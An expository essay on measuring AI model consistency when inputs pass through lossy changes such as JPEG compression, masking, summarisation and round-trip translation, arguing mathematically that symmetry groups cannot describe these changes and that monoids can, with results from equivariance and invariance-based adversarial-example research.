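# Testing whether AI models behave consistently when their inputs lose information

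## What is a lossy change to an input, and what is consistency?

To test whether an AI model is consistent, a tester changes its input and checks whether the output changes as it should. The tester might turn a photograph on its side, reword a question or translate a letter. Much of the theory behind such tests comes from the mathematics of symmetry, where every change can be exactly reversed. However, many of the changes that real inputs go through lose information and so cannot be reversed.

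When a photograph of a dog on a doorstep is saved at very low quality, the dog may still be recognisable while the house number on the door behind it becomes a smudge. Similarly, a three-sentence summary of a four-page hospital letter might name the patient's blood thinner but leave out the dose given in the letter. A model that recognised the dog in the original photograph should recognise it in the compressed copy, and a model that warned against adding aspirin after reading the full letter should give the same warning after reading the summary. But the house number is no longer legible and the dose is missing, so a model that states either as confidently as before is making a mistake, even if its answer hasn't changed.

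### Invariance, equivariance and groups

We treat a model as a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). The output may be a single answer, such as "dog", or a probability for each possible answer, such as 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox". Probabilities are useful here because a model can spread them more widely when its input contains less information, which it can't do with a single answer. A transformation t is a rule that turns each input into another input.

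Invariance means that a model f gives the same output when a change t is applied to its input: f(t(x)) = f(x) for every x. Equivariance means that the output changes in a matching way: f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)), where t′ is the expected change to the output. Suppose t rotates a photograph of a dog by a quarter turn. A classifier that answers "dog" both times is invariant. A model that outlines the dog should be equivariant, since the outline should turn with the picture. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) points out that invariance is the special case of equivariance in which t′ does nothing.

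Whether either property is desirable depends on the task. A half turn makes a 6 into a 9, so a digit reader that is invariant to half turns will misread at least one of them. Sometimes a property should hold only roughly. *Approximately Equivariant Neural Processes* (Ashman, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates a global temperature map from weather station readings. If the locations of all the readings shift, the map should shift with them, but only roughly, because the mountains, which affect temperature, stay where they are.

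The usual theory deals with families of transformations and requires each family to be a group. For example, the rotations of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group because they have four properties. Any two rotations in succession are equivalent to another in the set (closure), so rotating by 90 degrees and then 270 degrees is the same as rotating by 0. When three rotations are applied in a row, it does not matter which neighbouring pair is combined first (associativity). Rotating by 0 degrees changes nothing (identity). Every rotation can be undone by one in the set (inverses); for example, 270 undoes 90, and 180 undoes itself. These properties hold exactly on a square grid because each rotation only moves pixels to new places. A model is equivariant to the group if the equation above holds for every member of it.

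The demand for inverses is the one that causes trouble for changes that lose information.

### Consistency

In research on language models, consistency usually means that a model's output stays the same when the wording of its input changes but the meaning doesn't. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) used this definition in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They gave models pairs of sentences with a gap at the end, such as two sentences missing the name of a television channel, one using "premiered" and the other "originally aired", and counted how often the model filled both gaps with the same answer. A later review, *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), defines consistency more loosely, to include any similar use of language in similar settings and any avoidance of contradiction.

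A consistent model can still be wrong. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the type of question, and it was 100% consistent but 23% accurate. Accuracy can also hide inconsistency. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that two sets of answers can each be 50% correct without agreeing on a single question. Measuring consistency therefore requires comparing the answers to each question rather than total scores.

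The standard definition requires the changed input to preserve meaning, but a summary preserves only some of it. Elazar and colleagues count two different cities as contradictory answers about someone's birthplace, but not a city and the country that contains it, which suggests a way to loosen the definition. A model that answers "Lyon" from a full biography and "France" from a summary has changed its answer without contradicting itself. For inputs that lose information, a reasonable first definition is that the output should stay the same where the changed input still determines the answer, and should become vaguer or less confident where it doesn't.

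### How a change loses information

A transformation t is lossy when it is many-to-one, meaning that at least two different inputs x and x′ give the same result, t(x) = t(x′), so nobody can tell from that result alone which input produced it. Rewriting "5 December 2026" as "2026-12-05" is a relabelling rather than a lossy change, because a simple rule recovers the original exactly.

*Tamper-Evident Image Using JPEG Fixed Points* (Si and Lyu, 2025) describes how JPEG, the common format for photographs, compresses an image. The encoder separates brightness from colour, halves the resolution of the colour channels, and divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It then rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns, from completely flat to finely chequered, using one number, called a coefficient, for the strength of each pattern. Rewriting the blocks this way would lose no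 information in exact arithmetic.

The rounding that follows loses information. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number, and the decoder later multiplies by the step size. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 37 becomes 3.7, then 4, then 40. Every whole number from 35 to 44 is likewise stored as 4 and decoded as 40. Encoders normally use larger steps for finer patterns because human eyes are less sensitive to them. Many of those coefficients therefore become zero, which is roughly what happened to the house number.

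### Five changes compared

Compression is one of five changes that often appear in tests of models, and the differences between them matter for the theory.

| Change | What it removes | Is it random? | Does a repeat change anything? | Same type of input and output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression (save as JPEG, reopen) | Fine detail and some colour resolution | No | A little, for a few rounds, then nothing if the quality setting stays the same | Yes, pixels to pixels |
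| Occlusion (a grey patch over part of the image) | Everything under the patch | Only if the patch lands at random | No, if the patch stays in the same place | Yes |
| Recolouring | Nothing for a channel swap; hue for greyscale; differences between vivid colours for clipped saturation | No | No for greyscale; yes for a channel swap; yes for a saturation boost, until all colours hit the ceiling | Yes, unless greyscale leaves one channel in place of three |
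| Summarisation | Whatever the summary omits | Usually, when a language model writes it | Often, with further loss | Yes, text to text, though shorter |
| Round-trip translation | Distinctions that the other language does not mark, plus whatever the translator gets wrong | Usually, when a language model does it | Yes, and errors can pile up | Yes for the round trip; no for one leg of it |

The column on repeats concerns idempotence. A transformation is idempotent if applying it a second time has no further effect: t(t(x)) = t(x). Rounding to the nearest ten is idempotent, since 40 stays at 40, and so is converting to greyscale. Saving and reopening a JPEG is not quite idempotent. Reopening turns coefficients back into pixels, which have to be whole numbers between 0 and 255. This extra rounding shifts the coefficients slightly off their multiples of 10, and the next save may then round one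 of them differently. Si and Lyu prove that the image nevertheless stops changing after enough cycles. The rounding gap can never grow from one cycle to the next, the block has stopped changing if the gap stays equal, and the gap can take only finitely many values. In their experiments, a few cycles were enough.

All this assumes one fixed quality setting. *Evaluating Strong Idempotence of Image Codec* (2023) considers the more realistic case of an image that passes from user to user, with each device recompressing it at its own setting. It finds that even formats that are idempotent at a fixed setting have difficulty with this, because each change of setting rounds the values again and can add error. For example, a coefficient of 37 rounds to 40 at step 10, then to 34 at step 17, then to 30 back at step 10. The error is 3 after the first save and 7 after the third.

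Text is less stable than a JPEG image under repeated lossy changes. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had language models translate English documents into another language and back a hundred times. In one original news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000. After a hundred, a small car had received compensation and there had been an explosion. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, so the rate of decay means little for current systems. But nothing in the procedure itself pulls the text back towards a fixed point, as JPEG's rounding does for an image.

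Repeated summarisation has a similar problem. *ConCise* (2026) argues from the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that rewriting a text cannot add information about the facts behind it. If each new summary is based only on the previous summary and some fresh material, a fact that drops out stays out unless the fresh material contains it again. The theorem doesn't guarantee steady decline, because a round of summarisation can lose nothing.

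Summaries also differ from compressed images because they can add content that was not in the original, while a grey patch over a photograph only hides part of the image. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) treats summarisation as ordinary lossy compression, with a trade-off between the summary's length and its distance from the original, which describes what a summary leaves out. *MaxIM* (2026), which deals with training models to keep running summaries, treats the summariser as a random process that can also invent plausible text with no basis in the source.

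The column on types shows whether one can repeat a change or chain it with others. One cannot translate a text from English to Turkish twice in a row, because after the first translation it is no longer in English. Translation can also be many-to-one. "She is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" both become "o bir doktor", since Turkish has one pronoun for "she" and "he", and a translator going back to English has to guess which one to use.

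### Which recolourings have a reverse

Recolouring fits badly in a single row because some recolourings lose no information. A digital image stores red, green and blue values for each pixel. Swapping the red and blue channels changes the picture, but swapping them again restores it exactly. Shifting every hue by the same angle around the colour circle also loses nothing if the software stores hue as an angle, because adding 60 degrees and then subtracting 60 degrees returns the original.

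The same shift can be lossy if the software applies it directly to the red, green and blue values. Lengyel and colleagues built a network that treats a hue shift as a rotation in the space of those three values. Some colours then land outside the permitted range, and the software moves them to the nearest permitted colour. In *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024) measured how far images differed from the originals after the shift was reversed. The average error was more than 7% for every division of the colour circle they tried, apart from the trivial one and the division into thirds. Thirds work because a turn of 120 degrees only moves red to green, green to blue and blue to red, which is again a rearrangement of channels. Lengyel and colleagues found that the loss had limited consequences in practice, while Yang and colleagues attribute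 worse performance to it.

Saturation, the vividness of a colour, has a maximum. Yang and colleagues write an increase in saturation as min(x + s, c), where x is the old value, s the increase and c the maximum. With a maximum of 1 and an increase of 0.3, the values 0.8 and 0.9 both become 1, so any later decrease gives the same result for both. Yang and colleagues do treat saturation changes as a group, but only by approximating the range between 0 and 1 as an infinite line.

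Converting an image to greyscale is the simplest lossy change, and it shows why invariance isn't always desirable. A network that is given only grey images is automatically invariant to many changes of colour, but it does worse when the answer depends on colour. Lengyel and colleagues trained networks to name both a handwritten digit and its colour, with three colours and few examples of some combinations. Their equivariant network got 91% right, an ordinary one 72%, and the greyscale network 24%. A network that can't distinguish the three colours would be unlikely to get much more than a third right.

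### Conditional expectation and entropy

"Vaguer or less confident" needs numbers behind it, and two ideas from probability supply them.

The conditional expectation of a quantity is its average over all the cases that fit what one has seen. Suppose a JPEG file yields the coefficient 40, and the original was equally likely to be any whole number from 35 to 44. The conditional expectation of the original is then the average of those ten numbers, 39.5. For a yes-or-no question, the average is taken with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. If 70 of every 100 photographs that compress to a particular smudge had the house number 13, and the other 30 had 18, the conditional expectation for "it is 13" is 0.7, which is the probability of 13 for someone who sees only the smudge.

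Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find the truth. Entropy is 0 bits for a certainty, 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.88 bits for the 70-to-30 smudge, and about 3.3 bits for ten equally likely coefficients.

The conditional entropy H(X | t(X)) measures the loss as the average uncertainty about the original X that remains after one has seen the changed version t(X). For a channel swap, this is zero. For the rounding above, it is 3.3 bits per coefficient if the ten possible originals for each rounded value are equally likely, though whether those bits are needed depends on the question.

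Reversing the expression gives the uncertainty about the result for someone who knows the original. This is zero for JPEG at fixed settings and high for a language model that samples its words. *MaxIM* uses this quantity to capture invented text, but it is an imprecise measure of that, since a summariser that picks at random between two faithful phrasings also scores above zero.

### Why consistency matters for safety

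Safety tests use particular inputs, but a system in use receives altered versions of them. Users send screenshots of screenshots. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, may replace their history with a running summary as they work. *MaxIM* studies this setting. If the summary omits an early instruction such as "ask before deleting anything", the agent's good behaviour on the full transcript is weak evidence about what it will do next.

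One proposal for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, would use equivariance to define good behaviour itself. People would choose situations they consider morally or legally alike, such as the same embezzlement committed by two people with different names, and specify how the responses should correspond. The system passes if changing the situation and then asking for a response gives the same result as asking first and then changing the response in the corresponding way. The author calls this a research direction, describes its extension beyond computer vision as speculation, and admits having no obvious way to build a moral principle into a network. *Moral gauge theory*, another alignment proposal that draws on symmetry, comes with a similar warning.

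Critics of the equivariance proposal objected that a slight change of wording can completely change a sentence's representation inside a language model. The author's answer was to look for questions on which the model gives the same verdict in English and in German, with the model doing the translation. This check is sensible when the translation is faithful. But if the translation drops a distinction that the verdict depends on, the model is answering a different question in German, and a different answer may be correct.

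## Why can symmetry groups not describe lossy changes?

A lossy change cannot belong to a group because it has no inverse, and every member of a group must have one. Giving each lossy change a stand-in inside some group does not rescue the mathematics of groups, and neither does requiring models to be invariant to the change. Both failures can be proved in a few lines.

### A lossy change has no inverse

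A lossy transformation t maps two different inputs x and x′ to the same result, so t(x) = t(x′). If some transformation s undid t, then x = s(t(x)) = s(t(x′)) = x′, which is a contradiction because x and x′ are different. So t has no inverse, and it cannot belong to a group of transformations of the inputs, because every member of such a group must have one.

The proof relies on the group's identity being "do nothing". Without that condition, greyscale conversion would form a one-element group, since doing it twice is the same as doing it once. The usual theory includes this condition. For example, *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019), which analyses training models on altered copies of their data, requires the identity to leave every input unchanged.

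Two of the commonest alterations in that practice are crops and brightness changes, and Foster, Pukdee and Rainforth (2020), in *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning*, explain why neither fits into a group. A crop has no inverse because the pixels outside the frame are gone. Brightness changes fail on closure. The software multiplies every pixel by a factor from a limited range, and if the lowest permitted factor is 0.6, dimming twice multiplies by 0.36, which is outside the range. Allowing every positive factor would fix this on paper, but stored pixels are whole numbers with a maximum, so strong brightening clips them and dimming rounds them. (Foster and colleagues also write that the members of a group can be composed in any order. That is true only of some groups, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it.)

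Researchers often assume a group anyway. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) describes one workaround used in simulated two-dimensional scenes, where a shape that moves off one edge reappears at the opposite edge, so every movement can be undone. Objects in photographs don't reappear this way. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) assumes a group "for mathematical convenience" and adds that its results can be extended to other transformations.

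### A group treats masking as doing nothing

Perhaps we could instead represent each lossy change t by an element h(t) of some group. To preserve how the changes combine, h must represent s followed by t as the product h(t)h(s).

Now let e be an idempotent change, such as a grey mask over the left half of an image. Masking twice is the same as masking once, so h(e)h(e) = h(e). Since h(e) is in a group, it has an inverse. Multiplying both sides by that inverse gives h(e) = 1, the identity, so h maps masking half the image to the same group element as leaving it unchanged.

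JPEG compression at a fixed quality setting is only nearly idempotent, but a similar argument applies. Si and Lyu proved that every image eventually stops changing when it is saved repeatedly. Because there are only finitely many images of a given size, there is some number n such that no image changes after n saves. The (n + 1)th power of the group element for JPEG therefore equals its nth power, and cancelling shows that the element is again the identity.

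Blanking out the whole image does more damage. Call this change z, and let r be a quarter turn. Turning an image and then blanking it gives the same result as just blanking it, so h(z)h(r) = h(z), and cancelling h(z) gives h(r) = 1. The same argument gives h = 1 for every other change in the set. So once blanking is included, the group can no longer represent rotations as different from leaving the image unchanged, as it could before.

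Some lossy changes do have a non-trivial group as a stand-in. For example, if texts can be any length, the integers under addition can count deletions of a text's last sentence, with +1 for each deletion. But that group also contains −1, which would have to stand for restoring a deleted sentence, and no transformation of texts can do that.

Equivariance requires that f(e(x)) = e′(f(x)), where e changes the input and e′ is the matching change to the output. In the standard theory, e′ also comes from a group, so it can be undone. If e is masking, applying it twice is the same as applying it once, so e′(e′(f(x))) = e′(f(x)). Undoing one e′ on each side leaves e′(f(x)) = f(x). Masking the input therefore cannot change the output, and equivariance reduces to invariance.

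### Exact invariance forces equal answers

Suppose a tester requires a model f to be invariant under a change t, so that f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x. If t merges x and x′, then f(x) = f(t(x)) = f(t(x′)) = f(x′). The requirement therefore also forces the model to give the same answer for the original inputs x and x′.

Erasing the left sides of an 8's two loops leaves a 3. The right halves of the two digits are identical, so masking the left half of each produces the same picture. A model that is invariant to this mask must give the full 3 and the full 8 the same answer as the masked picture, so it can't tell the two digits apart. Having the model output probabilities doesn't help, because it would have to output the same ones for both digits. A model that is sure of the full digits and unsure of the masked ones behaves sensibly but fails the invariance test.

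If a model is invariant to a set of changes that includes blanking out the whole image, it must give every image the same answer as the blank one, so it is constant. Leaving that change out of the test isn't enough to avoid the problem. Hiding the left half and then the right half also produces a blank image, and a model that is invariant to each mask is invariant to applying both in turn, so it must also be constant.

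### Excessive invariance in trained networks

Like a constant model, real networks sometimes give the same answer to inputs whose correct answers differ. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) called this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Most research on adversarial examples, inputs built to fool a model, had looked at changes that alter the model's answer but are too small for people to notice. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the change alters the correct answer but not the model's answer.

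To find such examples, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backwards. It converts an image into an equally long list of numbers, uses the first few as scores for the possible classes, and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but got exactly the first image's scores. This worked on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to that of ordinary networks of the time. They also searched for similar pictures using an ordinary network, and approximately succeeded.

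A second experiment is closer to a lossy change. Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel, whose position gave away the answer, to each training image of a digit, then tested the networks on images without it. An ordinary network's error rate rose from zero to 73.8%, although the digits were intact, because it had learned to read the pixel and ignore the digit. They blame the standard training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough information to predict the label but not for using the rest. Adding a penalty for leaving class information among the ignored numbers cut the reversible network's error rate from 57% to 35%.

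*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied networks deliberately made invariant. These robust digit readers were designed to give the same answer whenever an image changes by less than some limit, such as a number of altered pixels or a maximum change in each pixel's brightness. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, the attack finds the training image of another digit that most closely matches the 8 after small shifts and rotations, then copies just enough of the difference to change the digit. Forty people labelled the resulting images, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

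The version that limits the number of altered pixels succeeded on 55 of 100 images, where it changed an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels. On those 55 images, an undefended network agreed with the human labels 80% of the time, and five robust networks agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. Another network was mathematically proven to keep the correct original label on at least 87% of test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 of the range from black to white. On 100 automatically altered images within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but the unchanged answer it guarantees is wrong when the alteration has changed the digit.

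*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) later found the same trade-off and a partial remedy. Training a digit reader on images with small adversarial changes raised its accuracy on such images from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered its accuracy on invariance-based examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds at once gave 79.0% accuracy on the first kind and 71.0% on the second.

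Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, extended the finding to ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Their algorithm moves from one photograph towards another in small steps, removing from each step the part that would change the model's confidence. It can start from a goose and end at what a person would call a terrier, while the model still classifies the picture as a goose with high confidence. I would give the endpoint less weight than the route, because the final picture is almost identical to a real terrier photograph and so is also an ordinary adversarial example. The newer finding is that confidence stays high along the whole straight line from the goose to the final picture, averaging 0.96 for one standard network, whereas it collapses partway along the line to an ordinary adversarial example.

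Models that answer questions about pictures have a similar fault. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared images with copies edited to change a count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. A small open model counted correctly in 138 of 197 originals, and in 131 of those 138 it gave the same number after the edit. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar number, a simple classifier could read the correct new count from an intermediate layer of the network. Zhou and colleagues also blurred images in seven stages, until outlines had disappeared. Across twelve benchmarks, between 29% and 48% of the answers from three small models never changed. The colours and layout that survive a blur may justify some of those answers, so the edited pictures are clearer evidence.

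### Is approximate symmetry enough?

The best reply in defense of groups is that the symmetry doesn't have to be exact. A slightly dimmed photograph can be brightened again with hardly any loss, and a model can be almost invariant to the dimming without confusing a 3 with an 8. Even for changes that form a group, exact symmetry has drawbacks. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that a network with exact rotational symmetry, for instance, learns the same thing from upright images as from randomly turned ones, so it can't use the fact that the images were upright.

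Foster and colleagues show that the approximate approach works. They penalised a network for how fast its internal description of an image changed as they adjusted brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The penalty needs no inverses, only a setting that can vary smoothly. On a test with 100 classes of small images, it raised accuracy from 52.3% to 54.1% for one network and from 57.9% to 58.9% for a larger one. They left crops and flips out of the penalty. A flip has no setting to vary, since an image is either flipped or not.

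Approximate invariance is a useful requirement only when the merged inputs should get nearly the same answer. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to "3", and suppose a change t may move it by at most δ. If t merges x and x′, both f(x) and f(x′) lie within δ of the same number, so they differ by at most 2δ. A good digit reader might give "3" a probability of 0.95 for a full 3 and 0.05 for a full 8. For a mask that merges them, δ must then be at least 0.45, which is too loose for a useful test. High-quality JPEG compression merges only photographs that should get nearly the same answer if the question is whether they contain a dog, but it may not if the question is about a distant house number.

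The size of a change in pixels doesn't reliably indicate whether it meets the condition. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same total size to the original photograph, where it was invisible. They also found that digit classifiers trained to ignore only very small changes, below 0.1 of the brightness range, were already worse on invariance-based examples than an undefended network. A better measure of distance would help, but they prove that it is as hard to build one that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes as it is to build a perfect classifier. With such a measure, anyone could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

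## How do monoids describe changes that cannot be undone?

A monoid is a set of elements with a way of combining any two of them, written mn for "n first, then m". It satisfies the group rules of closure, associativity and a "do nothing" identity, but its elements need not have inverses, so they can represent lossy changes. A semigroup need not have an identity either.

The elements are only labels until a monoid action gives each one an effect. An action of a monoid M on a set of inputs turns each m in M into a transformation x ↦ m·x. The identity must leave every x alone, and (mn)·x must equal m·(n·x). A model f is equivariant to M if

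f(m·x) = m·f(x) for every m and every x.

The dot on the right stands for a second action of M, on the model's outputs. Because M is a monoid, this action can destroy information too. If M were a group, the action would have to be reversible, so masking could not change the output.

If f is equivariant to two changes m and n, it is also equivariant to their combination, since f(m·(n·x)) = m·f(n·x) = m·(n·f(x)). A tester therefore only needs to check a set of basic changes that combine to produce the rest, although small errors can add up when the equation holds only roughly.

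### Masks and blurs

A mask is a set of pixels to paint grey, and the masks of an image form a monoid. Painting one set and then another is the same as painting their union, so the monoid's operation is union and its identity is the empty set. The order of the masks does not matter, and every mask is idempotent. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible masks, but the 10,000 masks that cover a single pixel generate all of them.

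Suppose a model labels each pixel of a photograph "grass", "not grass" or "unclear" from that pixel's colour alone, and labels the mask's shade of grey "unclear". Masking the photograph and then labelling it gives the same result as labelling it and then changing the masked labels to "unclear", so the model is exactly equivariant. A better model would also use the neighbouring pixels, so covering a patch of lawn might change the labels just outside the patch. The two results would then differ, and a test for exact equivariance would penalise the model for using context.

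A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, weighted by a bell curve. When one blur follows another, the variances of their curves add. Blurring with a standard deviation of 3 pixels and then 4 is the same as blurring once with 5, because 9 plus 16 is 25. The monoid is the non-negative variances under addition, with 0 as the identity. Blurs commute, as masks do, but unlike repeating a mask, repeating a blur softens the picture further.

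The blur also shows that a change can lack an inverse in its monoid without losing information. In exact arithmetic, a Gaussian blur weakens fine patterns but never reduces them to zero, so different images never become identical. No other blur can undo it, because blur strengths cannot be negative, but a different operation could. Information is lost when the software rounds each pixel to a whole number, which erases the faintest patterns. Monoids can describe both kinds of change, so a set of changes can form a monoid whether or not any of them loses information.

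### Deep scale-spaces

The best-known use of monoids in neural networks handles changes in the size of objects in images. A car is still a car when it is further away and takes up fewer pixels, but shrinking a digital image discards detail. In *Deep Scale-spaces*, Worrall and Welling (2019) built image networks that are equivariant to shrinking. They left out enlargement because it would require inventing detail.

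Keeping only every eighth pixel shrinks an image by a factor of 8 but creates false patterns, because details too fine for the small image appear as coarse ones. Blurring the image first remedies this. Worrall and Welling's semigroup consists of such blur-and-shrink operations, together with sideways shifts.

An ordinary convolutional network slides a filter, a small grid of weights, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The version for groups does the same with rotated or otherwise transformed copies of the filter. The semigroup correlation transforms the image instead:

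[ψ ⋆ f](s) = Σₓ ψ(x) L_s[f](x).

In this formula, f is the image (not the model), ψ is the filter, and L_s[f] is the image after change s. For each s, the formula gives one number that measures how well the filter matches the changed image.

For a group, either the filter or the image can be moved, because sliding the filter three pixels to the right is equivalent to sliding the image three pixels to the left. This equivalence relies on each move having an inverse. Without inverses, the two operations differ, and Worrall and Welling note that transforming the filter does not give equivariance. Transforming the whole image also allows changes such as blurring, which mix neighbouring pixel values rather than just moving them.

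The proof of equivariance takes one line. Apply a change t to the image before the correlation:

[ψ ⋆ L_t[f]](s) = Σₓ ψ(x) L_s[L_t[f]](x) = Σₓ ψ(x) L_st[f](x) = [ψ ⋆ f](st).

The middle step uses only the rule for combining actions. The changed image's response at s equals the original image's response at st, so the matching change to the output is a shift of index.

The network first converts the image into a stack of increasingly blurred copies, a step called lifting. If each level stands for a further halving, the halved photograph's response at level 0 equals the original's response at level 1, read at every second pixel. The original's response at level 0 does not affect this result, so the output loses its sharpest level when the photograph loses its finest detail. Later layers work on the stack. Functions that treat each number separately, such as replacing negative values with zero,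 preserve the equivariance because the action only moves numbers around.

The proof assumes infinitely many levels, whereas Worrall and Welling's trained networks had four. The top level of a halved image's response should match a fifth level of the original's, which doesn't exist. To limit the resulting error, they used filters that span at most two levels and alternated them with filters that span one. They measured the gap between the two sides of the equivariance equation, as a fraction of the expected response, in networks with eight levels and random weights. The gap was typically below 0.01, but it rose sharply wherever the calculation reached the end of the stack of levels.

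On Patch Camelyon, a collection of 327,680 small images of tissue to be classified as cancerous or not, the scale-equivariant network was 88.1% accurate and an ordinary one 87.0%. A network equivariant to rotations did better than both, at 89.8%. The gain was much larger on Cityscapes, where networks assign each pixel of a street scene to one of 19 classes. Two ordinary networks had mean average precision scores of 45.7 and 50.0, and the equivariant network scored 63.5. A version whose filters never combined levels scored slightly higher, at 64.8, although combining information across scales was part of the reason for the design. Worrall and Welling suspect that the ends of the stack caused this. They also warn that they had shrunk the ordinary networks to save computing power and that better scores had already been published.

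Neither experiment isolates the effect of equivariance, because objects came in the same range of sizes in training and testing.

### Morphological and U-Net successors

In *Scale Equivariant Neural Networks with Morphological Scale-Spaces* (2021), Sangalli, Blusseau and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits at one size and tested them at sizes from half to eight times the original. The equivariant networks recognised digits at unfamiliar sizes far better than an ordinary network did.

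They also replaced the Gaussian blur, which can smear the shapes that identify an object. The stack can use any family of operations as long as lifting is equivariant, meaning that shrinking and then lifting gives the same result as lifting and then shifting along the stack. Dilations, which make bright regions grow, and erosions, which make them shrink, can meet this condition, and their strengths add as those of blurs do. An opening is an erosion followed by an equally strong dilation, and it removes small bright specks. Two openings combine into one with the larger strength, so an opening of strength 3 followed by one of strength 5 is the same as the opening of strength 5 alone. Each opening is therefore idempotent, like a mask. In tasks that depended on shape, the networks built on these operations did better than the Gaussian one.

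The next step was a network that labels every pixel. A U-Net does this by shrinking its internal description of an image in stages and then enlarging it again. Sangalli, Blusseau and colleagues (2022) prove in *Scale Equivariant U-Net* that the enlarging step cannot be exactly equivariant to shrinking. For example, suppose shrinking keeps the first pixel of each pair and enlarging copies each pixel. Shrinking the rows (5, 1) and (5, 9) turns both into (5), and enlarging that gives (5, 5). Enlarging the rows first gives (5, 5, 1, 1) and (5, 5, 9, 9), and shrinking these returns the two different originals. The two orders therefore disagree for at least one row.

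A second flaw is in the final step, which flattens the stack into an image by taking the maximum across levels. Shrinking removes the sharpest levels, so the result changes if the maximum was in one of them. According to Sangalli and colleagues, averages and sums have the same problem, and earlier papers had not mentioned it.

Their network still performed well. After training on photographs of cats and dogs at one size, it outlined the animals more accurately than an ordinary U-Net at sizes from a quarter to four times the original. Once they randomly dropped parts of the stack during training, it also beat a U-Net trained on rescaled photographs. Each pass through the training data took 97 seconds instead of 24. A network based on Worrall and Welling's design, which enlarged its output only at the end, did not consistently handle new sizes better than the ordinary U-Net, so the algebra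 alone does not explain the improvement.

### Combined factors and agents' actions

Monoids are also useful when several properties of an input can change independently. In *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues study models that have seen, for example, red 3s and blue 7s but no blue 3s. They point out that a group describes size poorly, because a finite list of sizes forms a group only if enlarging the largest object produces the smallest. The natural numbers under addition don't have this problem, but they form a monoid rather than a group.

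If one monoid changes the digit and another the colour, pairs of elements, one from each, form a third monoid that changes both. Each combined change can be split into a digit change and a colour change, applied in either order. Ten changes of each kind give 100 combinations, but a system needs to learn at most the 20 individual changes. For a property such as size, where every increase is a repetition of "one step larger", it needs to learn only that step.

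Zhang and colleagues know how each change affects the output, because people designed the labels, and they train a network to make the matching change to the image. In a consistency test, by contrast, the tester knows how to compress a photograph but has to work out how compression should affect the answer.

*Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) applies the same algebra to agents that act on their surroundings. It treats two sequences of actions as the same element if, from any given starting state, both lead to the same final state. In one example, an agent moves on a two-by-two grid that wraps around, so stepping off one edge brings it back at the opposite edge. This gives a group of four elements: stay, move sideways, move vertically and move diagonally.

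If a wall is added between the two top squares and blocked moves do nothing, "right" leaves an agent in the top-left square where it is. From the top-right square, "right" wraps around to the top-left, so the move merges two states into one. An agent can still return to where it was, but the way back depends on where it started, so no single action undoes "right". The wall increases the number of elements from four to 26, and they form a monoid rather than a group. The monoid for another small world, with an item that the agent can eat only once, has 64 elements.

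Dean and colleagues then show that the equivariance condition for an agent's internal picture of the world takes the same form for monoids as for groups, because its derivation doesn't use inverses. Their work is purely mathematical, and they did not train an agent. If blocked moves are forbidden, some actions are undefined in some states, and the structure becomes a category, which the next section introduces.

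### What semigroup networks cannot represent

For groups, under certain conditions, all linear equivariant maps are convolutions, so a designer who uses only convolutions excludes none of them. Sangalli and colleagues point out that this fails for semigroups. For example, in a semigroup with two elements, a and b, where every product is a, a signal is a pair of numbers, f(a) and f(b). The correlation uses only f(a), so it cannot return the signal unchanged, although the map that does so is equivariant.

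An identity element closes this gap for finite monoids. Suppose H is linear and equivariant. The value of H(f) at u equals the value of u·H(f) at the identity, which by equivariance equals the value of H(u·f) at the identity. Because H is linear, this is a weighted sum of the values of u·f, and the weights are the filter of a correlation. The gap therefore comes from the lack of an identity rather than the lack of inverses.

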